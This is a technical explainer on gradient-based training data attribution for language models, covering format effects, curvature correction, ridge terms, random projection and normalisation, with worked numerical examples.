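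Suppose the model answers the multiple-choice question on Curie's birthplace with a letter and then the city, "B Warsaw". Before the letter, it gives "B" a probability of 0.4, "C" 0.1 and "The", which could begin a full sentence, 0.5, so the errors are −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. Before the city, it gives "Warsaw" 0.8 and "Paris" 0.2, so the errors are −0.2 and 0.2.

The quiz about rivers contains a question whose answer is "C". If the model is just as inclined to begin with "The", its errors there are 0.1 for "B", −0.6 for "C" and 0.5 for "The". The dot product with the query's errors is −0.06 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.13. With similar made-up probabilities for the other documents, the last layer gives:

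| Query token | Training token | Error similarity | Activation similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B" | "C" in the quiz | 0.13 | 10 | 1.30 |
| "Warsaw" | "Warsaw" in the statement | 0.24 | 4 | 0.96 |
| "Warsaw" | "Paris" in the biography | −0.12 | 4 | −0.48 |

The quiz question ranks first although it is about rivers and its correct letter differs from the query's. Both texts have the same layout just before the answer, which makes their activations similar, and both gradients move probability away from "The" and towards an option letter. If the model had already learned to begin with a letter, this shared error would disappear and the quiz question would get a slightly negative score for the query.

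The contexts of the statement and the biography are equally similar to the query's, since both are about Curie. But training on the biography makes "Paris" more likely where the correct word in the query is "Warsaw", so its contribution is negative. A shared subject makes a contribution larger, but the errors determine whether it is positive or negative.

The influence score also depends on the size of the errors. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) writes the score as the similarity of two examples multiplied by a measure of how strongly each example's loss responds to the model's output, so even very similar examples get a low score when the errors are small.

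### How the layers differ

The first layer of a language model looks up a vector for each token. Its input is a list with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The activation factor is the dot product of two such lists, which is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they are not, so only shared tokens contribute to gradient similarity in this layer.

Yeh and colleagues' attribution method, TracIn-WE, uses only the first layer's gradients. Its scores still partly reflect meaning, because the output gradient reaches the first layer through all the later ones and so depends on the whole sentence. Two texts that share no ordinary words can also get a nonzero score, because the same special tokens mark the start and end of every text.

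A layer's bias, a set of constants that the layer adds to its output for every token, is at the other extreme. It behaves like a weight whose input is always 1, so its activation similarity is the same for every pair of tokens, regardless of context. In a small news classifier that Yeh and colleagues trained, only 102 of 21,222 parameters (not counting the word vectors) were biases, yet the total size of their gradients over training exceeded that of the gradients of all the other weights. Most of the bias gradients cancelled out, and the biases hardly changed.

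In the same classifier, the average cosine between the gradients of two examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.075, 0.21 and 0.23 in the last. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to "shared logic" in the later layers, where different examples activate much the same features. When they deleted the training examples ranked highest by first-layer gradients and retrained, the model's output for the correct class fell by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.016 when they used last-layer gradients. They caution that this may not hold for models that generate text.

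### Shared words in small models, shared themes in large ones

Grosse and colleagues found that for several queries, including the shutdown dialogue, the top results shared words with the query in a generative model with 810 million parameters and a theme with it in one with 52 billion. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, the smaller model's list included a court document about the clips that hold up a lift, while the larger model's list included a passage that calculates an average number of friends. For a Python program that searches a sorted list, one of the larger model's top results did the same task in Java.

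The contrast was smaller for simple factual queries. For a sentence on how economists measure inflation, both models' lists included texts that mentioned the Consumer Price Index. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 results for such queries often contained the needed information at every model size.

These lists leave out some high-ranking results. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences often looked irrelevant when almost all their influence came from a handful of tokens. They marked these results as spurious and normally showed the next one down, though they could not say whether the scores reflected an error in the method or a real effect. The examples therefore show less accidental word matching than the raw rankings do.

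In the top and bottom layers, the most influential sequences closely matched the query's tokens, while the more abstract matches came mostly from the middle layers. An attribution method that uses only some of the layers may therefore favour one kind of resemblance over another.

The most surprising finding from Grosse and colleagues was that a training sentence's influence depended on word order. They invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and used the name as the answer to trace. They then computed the influence that possible training sentences would have on that answer. Reworded sentences kept a high influence as long as the name came after the description of the office, but the influence dropped sharply when the name came first. Removing the office from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from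 the name alone.

The token-pair formula may explain this. In the query, the words about the office shape the activations, and the name determines the prediction errors. A training sentence in the same order matches the query on both activations and errors at the same pair of tokens. In the reversed sentence, the name is part of the context and the errors concern the office, so no pair of tokens matches closely on both. Grosse and colleagues similarly suggest that the model represents words it has read in its lower layers and words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so an update to one representation does not affect the other.

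The same effect appears in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one sequence of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116. When the Mandarin came first in each pair, the influence fell to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

A gradient method might therefore give a low score to a page that says "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie" when the query ends in "Warsaw". Whether this would be a mistake depends on what the model learns from such a page. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to connect the two orders in ways a local approximation misses.

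Later evidence on these findings is mixed. Choe and colleagues' results with LoGra fit the pattern of scale, since the top texts resembled the output more closely for Llama3-8B-Instruct than for the smaller Pythia-1.4B. But in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings across several tasks. They blame errors in approximating the curvature correction, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the possibility that a model's parameters change without a matching change in its behaviour. If they are right, a top-ranked text that matches the output abstractly could reflect the gradients correctly and still reveal little about why the model behaves as it does.

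### Answer format against task

Benchmarks make it hard to tell whether gradients are similar because of task or format, since the two tend to go together. For instance, tests of factual knowledge are often multiple choice, so their gradients could be similar because of the knowledge or the layout. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated task from format by writing the same questions in different formats.

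They used five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (finding the answer in a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of code). Each benchmark appeared in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

- a binary judgement, answered True/False or Yes/No;
- a choice of four options, with the labels A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4;
- the answer itself inside a short piece of JSON, a standard format for structured data.

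This gave 35 datasets. Kim and colleagues took 64 examples from each and computed, for each example, the gradient of the average loss on the answer tokens. They left out the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back, and compressed the rest of the gradient to 16,384 values with a sparse random projection. To compare two datasets, they paired every example in one with every example in the other and averaged the cosine similarity of the gradients over all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs.

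These averages need a correction for noise. Suppose each gradient has length 1 and consists of a part common to its dataset and a part specific to the example. The specific parts are unrelated, so they add nothing to the average cosine, but they take up some of each gradient's length. This makes the average smaller than the cosine between the common parts. The size of the reduction depends on the dataset's coherence, which is the average cosine between two different examples within it.

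If the coherences of two datasets are 0.04 and 0.0625, their common parts have lengths of 0.2 and 0.25, the square roots. An average cosine of 0.02 between the datasets then gives a corrected value of

0.02 / √(0.04 × 0.0625) = 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4

The correction therefore recovers the angle between the two common directions, but in this illustration the cosine between single examples still averages only 0.02. In an attribution method that compares single examples, the parts peculiar to each example could matter more than one would expect from the strong alignment of their datasets.

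Kim and colleagues found a corrected cosine near 0.4 when two datasets had the same format but different tasks. The cosine was near 0 when the same benchmark appeared in two different format classes. Pairs that shared neither task nor format class averaged −0.001, so sharing only the task made practically no difference.

The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. It also held at ten points each in the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia, and after each stage of OLMo's later training. Within this size range, gradient similarity did not shift from format towards content as models got larger. This doesn't contradict the findings of Grosse and colleagues, whose largest model was four times bigger and who traced a model's outputs to pretraining documents, whereas Kim and colleagues compared fine-tuning examples with one another. Ruis and colleagues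 later traced outputs to pretraining documents for reasoning.

Shared answer tokens probably account for part of the alignment. Kim and colleagues left out the vocabulary weights so that overlap between answer tokens could not cause the similarity, but this removes only the direct effect. The output gradients in all the earlier layers still come from the prediction errors, so two examples with the answer "B" will tend to have similar output gradients. The same probably applies to the JSON answers, which all begin with the same few tokens.

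The alignment within the four-option class is more convincing, because questions with the options A–D aligned with questions with the options 1–4, even though the two sets share no answer tokens. Unfamiliarity with the format, as in the example with "The", cannot easily explain all of the alignment either, since it persisted in instruction-trained models. Choosing a label from a list may use much of the same machinery whatever the labels and the subject.

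The near-zero value for a shared task also needs careful interpretation, because a gradient computed on "True" or "B" reflects the question's content only indirectly, through the context. Only the JSON class spells out the answer, so the experiment can't compare two classes that both name Warsaw, as an encyclopaedia sentence and a written answer would.

It also averages over all pairs of questions. Even if two datasets contained the same 64 questions, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs would match a question with its own rewritten version. The result shows that school mathematics has no common gradient direction across formats, but not whether a gradient can pick out one particular question or fact. Hinterleitner and colleagues' paraphrase test suggests that it can when the format stays the same.

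The study covers only English questions in a fine-tuning format, and Kim and colleagues chose the format classes themselves. They measured gradient similarity but did not retrain any models to test how the examples would change a model's answers.

### What LESS selected

The finding is directly relevant to LESS, which selects fine-tuning data for a target task. Xia and colleagues say LESS goes "beyond surface form cues" and finds data that uses the reasoning the target task needs.

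The LESS paper gives the example of a Bengali question from TydiQA, a benchmark that requires finding a short answer in a passage. BM25 returned a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise. RDS, a baseline that compares the model's hidden states, returned a Bengali example of hate-speech detection. The top example from LESS was in English, but it was also a question to be answered from a passage.

LESS's choice of this example is good evidence that it matches more than words or language. It is weaker evidence that LESS matches reasoning, because the example also has the same format as the query (a passage, a question and a short answer), so a method that matched only format could have chosen it.

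Kim and colleagues examined the examples that LESS had selected for three targets, using the lists that Xia and colleagues released. Each list holds 13,533 examples, the top 5% of the pool. A set of rules sorted the examples by answer format and agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. For each format, they divided its share of the selected examples by its share of the pool. The last column below gives this ratio for the target's own format, next to the benchmark scores of Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on 5% of the pool:

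| Target | Answer format | Random | BM25 | RDS | LESS | Format ratio in LESS's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | Option letter | 46.5 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 50.2 | 3.7 |
| BBH, hard reasoning tasks | Reasoning steps, then answer | 38.9 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 2.4 |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 52.7 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 | 1.9 |

For every target, LESS selected examples in the target's own format more often than chance would. The ratio for BBH falls to 1.7 if every example from a source of worked reasoning is labeled as reasoning steps, but it is still the highest ratio for that target.

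A format's ratio is a poor guide to how common the format was among the selected examples. Letter answers made up 0.9% of the pool, so with a ratio of 3.7 they were about 3% of the MMLU selection, or roughly 450 examples. Long written answers made up 67.7% of the pool, so with a ratio of 0.2 they were about 14% of the selection. For MMLU, LESS mainly reduced the share of long answers, and most of the examples it selected were in neither format.

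LESS still beat the other methods on all three targets, so its selections helped. RDS ranks examples by hidden states, which resembles a gradient ranking that uses only the activation factor. It did worse than random selection on every target, which suggests that much of LESS's usefulness comes from the prediction errors. The comparison is loose because RDS takes only one hidden state per example, from the final layer.

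The improvement could come from shared reasoning, shared format, or both. A model trained on single-letter answers may well score higher on a test that requires them, and Kim and colleagues accept that matching the format often helps. They dispute only the interpretation of LESS's results. One way to settle this would be to fine-tune a model on random examples with the same mix of formats as LESS's selection. If it did as well as a model trained on LESS's selection, format would be enough to explain the improvement.

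### Agreement with other rankings

If gradients respond so strongly to form, a cheaper measure of resemblance might produce much the same ranking. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested this with 12 methods in four groups:

- four based on gradients (plain, scaled to length 1, adjusted for the Adam optimiser, and corrected for curvature);
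- three based on the model's internal states, two of them on its final hidden states and one on its attention patterns;
- two based on separate embedding models;
- three based on shared words, including BM25.

The experiments used seven language models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on five datasets. The datasets covered general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, the experiments compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents.

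One of Schoenegger and Roth's measures is the rank correlation between two methods' scores for all the documents. Another measures whether the methods agree on which of two documents matters more. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents and fitted a simple model that uses one method's scores to predict which document in a pair the other ranks higher, where random guessing would be right half the time.

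Gradient rankings had little in common with the others, and their correlation with embedding rankings was negligible. When one method was used to predict which of two documents another would rank higher, accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only if both methods belonged to the same group. Across groups, only pairings of an embedding method with a word-based one exceeded 0.65. Keywords, embeddings and hidden states therefore predicted a gradient method's ordering correctly no more than about 65% of the time, and this varied little with the model or the dataset.

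Schoenegger and Roth's comparison with keyword search is indirect. They described each document by its BM25 scores against all the training documents and compared these lists, so two documents count as similar if they share words with the same other documents. An ordinary BM25 search might agree with gradients more or less than this version did. Random documents are also mostly irrelevant to any given query, and agreement about them matters less than agreement about the few at the top of the ranking. But a third measure, which gives the top more weight, also showed weak agreement between the groups.

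Low agreement shows that gradients measure something other than shared words or general similarity of meaning. It doesn't show that gradients measure influence, because Schoenegger and Roth compared the methods with each other, not with retrained models.

They read the nearest neighbours of selected examples in 60 comparisons between methods, and their findings resemble the format effect. For one reading-comprehension question, all the nearest examples by gradient had numbers or dates as answers. For another, the answers all said that the passage lacked the information. For some coding tasks, the nearest examples shared an answer layout but had no clear connection with the problem. In the general instruction data, examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request appeared next to examples in which it states when its knowledge ends. The subjects differ, but in both the assistant gives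 a fixed kind of reply.

The low agreement also matters for searches that narrow the corpus with a method that needs less compute before computing gradients. Grosse and colleagues did this in some of their searches, using a keyword score called TF-IDF. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a stand-in from the same group as the method it replaces. A keyword filter is likely to discard some documents that a gradient method would have ranked highly, and no one could tell from the final list that they were missing.

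## How curvature correction and normalisation change the ranking

A plain dot product gives every direction in a gradient the same weight. Most attribution methods change these weights before comparing gradients, by multiplying by an inverse curvature matrix, scaling each gradient to length 1, or both. These steps can completely reorder a ranking, and most of LoGra's accuracy on GPT-2 small came from the curvature correction.

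### Shrinking common directions

Methods for large models usually estimate the curvature matrix from the training gradients themselves, as the average of their outer products:

F = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

Each diagonal entry of F is the mean square of one gradient entry over the training data, so curvature is high in directions where many training examples have large gradients and low where few do. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of F shrinks its components in the common directions and enlarges those in the rare ones.

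Take gradients with two entries, one for a subject that many training documents share and one for a specific fact. The query's gradient is (10, 1). A topical document, which covers the subject but not the fact, has the gradient (10, 0), and a specific document, which states the fact, has (2, 3). The dot product puts the topical document first:

- topical: 10 × 10 + 1 × 0 = 100
- specific: 10 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 23

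If the curvature is 100 along the subject and 1 along the fact, the inverse divides the first product in each sum by 100 and leaves the second alone. The order reverses:

- topical: 100/100 + 0/1 = 1
- specific: 20/100 + 3/1 = 3.2

F often has no inverse, because a large model has more parameters than training examples. Methods therefore add a constant λ, the ridge term, to every diagonal entry before inverting it. With a ridge of 100, the two curvatures become 200 and 101, and the topical document ranks first again, with a score of 0.5 against 0.13. In this example, any ridge above about 2.9 puts the topical document first. Once the ridge is much larger than every curvature, F + λI is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, so the ranking is the same as with the plain dot product.

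A very small ridge has its own danger, because a rare direction may be nothing but noise. Add a third direction with a curvature of only 0.01. Suppose the query has an entry of 0.2 there by chance, and so does an unrelated page whose other entries are zero. The scores are now:

| Document | Dot product | Curvature, no ridge | Ridge 1 | Ridge 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
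| Specific | 23 | 3.2 | 1.70 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated | 0.04 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

Without a ridge, the unrelated page ranks first because of one accidental match. A ridge of 1 suppresses the effect of that match and keeps the specific document ranked above the topical one.

The correction depends only on how common a direction is. The subject in this example has high curvature because many documents share it. Pages about Marie Curie are rare in a web corpus, so directions specific to her probably have low curvature, and the inverse would enlarge them for both the biography and the statement of her birthplace. Curvature correction should therefore help more against common kinds of resemblance, such as a frequent layout, than against a shared but unusual topic.

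F is also only an approximation of the Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this matrix, known as the empirical Fisher, uses the gradients for the words that actually came next in the training text. K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate a different matrix, the true Fisher, which uses words sampled from the model's predictions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defends using the observed words because the influence function is derived from the actual training loss.

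### How much the rare directions matter

A more accurate curvature matrix seems to give better scores. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) compared approximations of the Hessian in a controlled classification setting and found that the more accurate ones consistently improved the influence scores.

Part of the reason may lie in the rare directions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that multiplies by the inverse Hessian approximately, refining the answer at each step. The answer converges first in the high-curvature directions. Stopping after J steps of size α has nearly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the ridge, so 200 steps of size 0.005 act like an extra ridge of 1, even if nobody chose to add one.

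ASTRA uses EK-FAC to speed up the slow directions. It reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings. For one convolutional image network, ASTRA averaged over several trained models reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

Wang and colleagues tested the directions separately on two small image datasets. They kept only the directions with curvature above a threshold, and lowered the threshold in steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS rose substantially as they added low-curvature directions. So in these networks the rare directions carried information about the effects of retraining, and a large ridge would have discarded much of it. It is less clear whether this holds for a language model with billions of parameters, because noisy gradients and heavy compression both make small entries less reliable.

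Methods for setting the ridge vary. For LoGra and TrackStar, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* sets it to a thousandth of the average diagonal entry in each block of the matrix. In the two-direction example, this would be about 0.05, small enough to keep the specific document ranked first. *Traceprop* (2026) also sets the ridge in proportion to the average curvature, but tunes the multiplier for each part of the network on held-out data.

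A large ridge can make a method look more dependable than it is. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) compared curvature estimates for models that process images and text. The empirical Fisher appeared stable, but largely because the ridge dominated most directions. When the ridge dominates like this, the method is close to a plain dot product, even though its formula contains a curvature matrix.

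### What projection does to an inverse

Most of these methods compress the gradients before they estimate the curvature. For a training gradient g, a query gradient q and a projection matrix P, they replace

gᵀ (F + λI)⁻¹ q

with

(Pg)ᵀ (P F Pᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Pq)

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma covers distances between gradients but not the inverse of P F Pᵀ. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) gives the conditions under which random projection preserves the influence score.

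The inverse curvature matrix magnifies small errors. Suppose compression turned the query gradient (10, 1) into (10, 1.1). Its length would change by only 0.1%, which hardly affects any distance, but the specific document's corrected score would rise by 9%, from 3.2 to 3.5. Compression also alters the curvature matrix, which can give a low-curvature direction a quite different weight.

Without a ridge term, projection preserves every score among the training gradients only if P sends no nonzero combination of them to zero. If P sent such a combination g to zero, the projected influence of g on itself would be 0, but the true value gᵀF⁻¹g is positive. To avoid this, P must keep at least as many values as the rank of F, which is the number of independent directions among the training gradients. In large models, this is typically close to the number of training examples. Chang and colleagues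 searched 365 million passages, so each projected gradient would need about 365 million values, but TrackStar keeps 65,536.

With a ridge term, the required size depends instead on the effective dimension. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of F, meaning its curvatures along its own axes, then

d(λ) = Σⱼ σⱼ / (σⱼ + λ)

An eigenvalue far above the ridge adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension, and one far below it adds almost nothing. For the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and a ridge of 1, the effective dimension is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 2.49, compared with a rank of 4. A ridge of 100 lowers it to 0.60.

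Hu and colleagues prove that a projection dimension in proportion to d(λ)/ε², plus a term for the permitted probability of failure, keeps the error in every score below

ε √(gᵀF⁻¹g) √(qᵀF⁻¹q)

They also construct cases in which a random projection with substantially fewer values fails. The error bound depends on the sizes of the two gradients, not on their score. As with plain projection, the error can therefore hide a weak but real connection.

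The ridge makes compression easier by making the low-curvature directions unimportant, but those directions may hold the specific fact. In the two-document example, a ridge of 100 cuts the effective dimension from 2 to 0.51 but also ranks the topical document first. Compression would then accurately preserve a score that favours topical resemblance.

LoGra and TrackStar project each layer's gradient from both sides, which reduces accuracy. The matching curvature estimate, K-FAC, treats a layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the activations and one for the output gradients. (A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.) Hu and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds, but that each side needs enough values for its own effective dimension. For an error of ε, each side's requirement grows as 1/ε², so the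 total, their product, grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many values, compared with four times as many for an unstructured projection.

Without a ridge, each side must keep as many values as the rank of its own matrix. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that could mean keeping all 4,096 on each side, with no compression, whereas LoGra's example keeps 64.

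Projection can cause another error when a query differs from anything in the training data. Such a query's gradient may point partly outside the span of the training gradients. In the exact formula, that outside part contributes nothing to any score. But projection mixes directions, so the outside part can overlap with a training gradient by accident and produce a false score. Hu and colleagues call this leakage. Their bound on leakage falls as the projection dimension grows and rises steeply as the ridge shrinks. The bound also requires a projection dimension proportional to the full rank, so it is a weaker guarantee than the one for training gradients.

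The experiments gave milder results than the worst cases. They used three small classifiers, 500 test images and 5,000 training images, so the rank was at most 5,000. The eigenvalues fell off quickly, so the effective dimension was well below the rank at moderate ridge values. Once the projection dimension was about as large as the effective dimension, the error began to fall as predicted, and leakage also faded quickly.

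Increasing the ridge kept reducing the error that projection introduced into the scores, but the LDS, which measures how well the scores predict retraining, usually peaked at an intermediate value. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest first choosing the ridge by its LDS on a validation set, using a large projection dimension. That dimension can then be reduced to between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension at the chosen ridge. This is sensible for a small classifier, but measuring the LDS takes too much compute for a large language model.

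### How TrackStar builds its score

TrackStar combines the curvature correction with unit length. Chang and colleagues first turn each text z, whether a training passage or a query, into a vector

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

and then take the cosine between the vectors for the passage and the query. Reading from right to left, the steps are:

- Division by √V, entry by entry. V is a running estimate of each parameter's mean squared gradient, which the optimiser Adafactor already keeps during training. Both texts go through this step, so each product in the comparison ends up divided by V. This amounts to a curvature correction that uses only the diagonal.
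- Projection by P, from both sides as in LoGra. The layers form 16 blocks with 4,096 values each, or 65,536 in total.
- Multiplication by R^(−1/2), where R is the curvature matrix of the projected gradients. Applying the inverse square root to both texts gives the full inverse R⁻¹ in their dot product.

As in LESS, the optimiser correction comes before the projection. Otherwise, the projection would spread the unusually large gradients of a few parameters across all the kept values.

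When Chang and colleagues estimated R from training passages alone, the same passages kept appearing for many different queries. These passages largely mimicked the template of the questions, such as "is located in the following country". The template was common among the queries but evidently not common enough in the corpus to have high curvature. TrackStar therefore mixes two estimates:

R = α R_query + (1 − α) R_train

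Here R_query comes from the gradients of the whole set of test questions.

Suppose the first direction in the two-document example stands for the template instead of the subject. Its curvature is 1 in the corpus but 100 among the queries, and the fact's curvature is 1 in both. Correction with R_train alone leaves the scores unchanged, so the document that mimics the template scores higher than the specific document, 100 to 23. With α = 0.9, the template's curvature becomes 90.1, and the specific document scores higher, 3.2 to 1.1.

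Using the queries alone would greatly enlarge components that happen to be rare among them, and with few queries R_query might have no inverse. Chang and colleagues chose α so that the query estimate outweighs the training estimate for roughly the 1,000 largest components out of 65,536. This gave α = 0.90 for a collection of Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for the full web corpus, where longer passages have larger gradients.

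The mixture makes a passage's score depend on which other questions are in the set. If the questions are varied but share a template, they have little else in common, so the correction mainly shrinks the directions that represent the template. If every question were about Marie Curie, it would also shrink the directions that represent her, and if the set contained only one question, it would shrink that question's own gradient. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which features to down-weight is "somewhat subjective".

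They tested each part of the method on the same facts and Wikipedia sentences as in their comparison with keyword search. The table gives two measures. The one-step effect, also used in that comparison, is the average rise in the correct answer's probability. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all the facts, of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact.

| Optimiser correction | Curvature matrix R | Unit length | Mean reciprocal rank | One-step effect |
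|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | No | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| No | None | Yes | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| No | Training | Yes | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| Yes | None | Yes | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| Yes | Training | Yes | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| Yes | Mixed | Yes | 0.365 | 0.90% |

The first row resembles TracIn with a single checkpoint, the third is LoGra's method, and the fourth is close to LESS. Normalising to unit length made the largest difference on both measures. Adding the curvature matrix then raised the one-step effect from 0.65% to 0.85%. The optimiser correction added little further, probably because it and the curvature matrix approximate the same thing.

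Mixing in the queries mainly helped find sentences that state the fact. It raised mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365, but the one-step effect only from 0.87% to 0.90%. The sentences that mimicked the template evidently raised the probability of the answer almost as much as the sentences that replaced them.

In the full corpus of 365 million passages, unit length mattered even more. With the optimiser correction alone, the one-step effect was 0.04%. Unit length raised it to 1.95%, and the mixed curvature matrix raised it to 2.11%.

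Chang and colleagues found these gains somewhat surprising. Scaling gradients to unit length and using the mixed matrix both lower the rank of passages that change the model broadly, and one might expect those passages to have large effects on the query too. They conclude that the corrections remove noise. The optimiser may also help explain the gains, because Adafactor normally limits the size of a single update, so a passage with a very large gradient cannot move the model in proportion to it.

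### What unit length removes and what it discards

Without normalisation, a training example with a very large gradient can score highly for almost any query. When Chang and colleagues searched the full corpus without it, they often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, have a similar problem because gradients from the noisiest stages can dominate the total. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) normalises gradients for this reason.

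Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) noticed that influence functions often return outliers and mislabelled examples, and return the same ones for many different queries. Their method, *RelatIF*, therefore normalises influence, ranking training examples by how much each could change the query's loss for a fixed amount of overall change to the model.

Write I(z, q) for the influence of example z on query q. Giving z extra weight ε changes the query loss by about ε I(z, q), and changes the model's losses in general by about ε √I(z, z), measured as a root mean square. If the general change may not exceed δ, the largest allowed weight is δ/√I(z, z), and the largest effect on the query is δ times

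I(z, q) / √I(z, z)

This ratio is the relative influence of z. Since I(z, z) = gᵀF⁻¹g is the squared length of F^(−1/2)g, the ratio ranks examples exactly as a cosine between curvature-corrected gradients does. TrackStar's unit length is therefore a form of relative influence. (Barshan and colleagues also define a version that limits the change in the parameters instead, by dividing by the length of H⁻¹g.)

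Relative influence selected more varied and more typical training examples than ordinary influence functions did in a test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When each method picked the top training example for every image, ordinary influence functions returned only 2,704 different examples, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.17. Relative influence returned 8,776 different examples, with an average probability of 0.94.

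For 100 of the test images, they also deleted the top example and retrained the classifier:

| Method that chose the deleted example | Rise in loss on the query | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

Relative influence kept about 80% of the ordinary influence function's effect on the query, with about 8% of its effect on everything else. This is good evidence that an example can matter to one prediction without changing the whole model much. But the nearest neighbour, chosen by image resemblance, did almost as well. The query's share of the change (the first column divided by the second) is 0.13 for relative influence, 0.11 for the nearest neighbour and 0.01 for the ordinary influence function. The margins of error on the query effects are large, so 0.13 and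 0.11 are practically the same, although relative influence found examples with nearly twice the effect of the nearest neighbour.

Normalising can also make a list of influential examples look more convincing by making the examples more alike. In one test, a network that classifies surnames by language was given the Russian name "Vasyukov". Ordinary influence returned Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Nasikan". Relative influence returned names ending in "kov", such as "Gasyukov" and "Haryukov". Barshan and colleagues consider this the better explanation for a user, and it may well be, since the model probably uses the ending. But a search for similar spelling could have produced the same list. They add that someone looking for errors in a dataset may prefer to see the mislabelled examples too.

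Scaling gradients to unit length discards information about how strongly each example affects the model. In the two-document example, dividing each entry by the square root of its curvature turns the query into (1, 1), the topical document into (1, 0) and the specific document into (0.2, 3). The specific document then leads by 3.2 to 1 in influence score, but only by 0.75 to 0.71 in cosine. Suppose a third document, perhaps a page that the model already predicts almost perfectly, has a gradient of (0.02, 0.03), a hundredth of the specific document's. Its influence score would be just 0.032, but its cosine would be the same as the specific document's, 0.75.

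A cosine therefore estimates how concentrated the document's effect is on the query, rather than what would happen if someone deleted the document. This is closer to measuring specific influence than a raw dot product is, but it can rank a negligible effect above a large one.

### Learning a weight for each part of the network

Curvature matrices set the weight of each direction by a formula. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, instead learn one weight for each group of parameters, usually a layer or a part of one. The score becomes

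score(z, q) = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(z, q)

where sⱼ is the contribution of group j under an existing method such as TRAK or EK-FAC, and no weight wⱼ is negative.

Learning the weights requires no examples with known influence. The procedure scores the training data for a set of queries and treats the top k examples as provisional positives. It then adjusts the weights to raise the average score of these examples relative to the size of all the scores, picks a new top k, and repeats. The whole process usually takes less than a minute because the contributions sⱼ are computed only once.

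Giving different layers different weights improved predictions of actual retraining results. For GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, the LDS rose from 0.063 to 0.092 for TracIn, from 0.114 to 0.129 for LoGra and from 0.151 to 0.183 for EK-FAC. The weights therefore helped even methods that already correct for curvature.

The learned weights can also favour one kind of resemblance over another. Li and colleagues made 600 images, with 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on all of them and asked it for combinations, such as a watercolour of a particular Pokémon in a bamboo forest. To learn weights for style, they used queries that varied the style and left the subject and background open, and they did the same for the other two. The table shows what percentage of the top ten training images matched each element of the query,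 for subjects, styles and backgrounds that played no part in learning the weights:

| Weights | Same subject | Same style | Same background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 61.8 | 17.5 |
| Learned for subject | 50.6 | 30.6 | 18.4 |
| Learned for style | 15.2 | 73.0 | 10.9 |
| Learned for background | 29.8 | 41.4 | 26.6 |

The unweighted method mostly returned images in the same style as the query. With the weights specialised for subject, half of the results showed the query's subject. The weights for background worked less well, and still returned more images that matched the query's style than its background. Still, different parts of the network carry different kinds of similarity, and a single overall score does not show which kind produced a match.

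The test for subject and style counted any training image with the right label as a true source. The researchers did not delete those images and retrain to see whether the subject or the style changed. The test also used only images. Separating a topic from a single fact in text could be much harder, because one layer may carry both.

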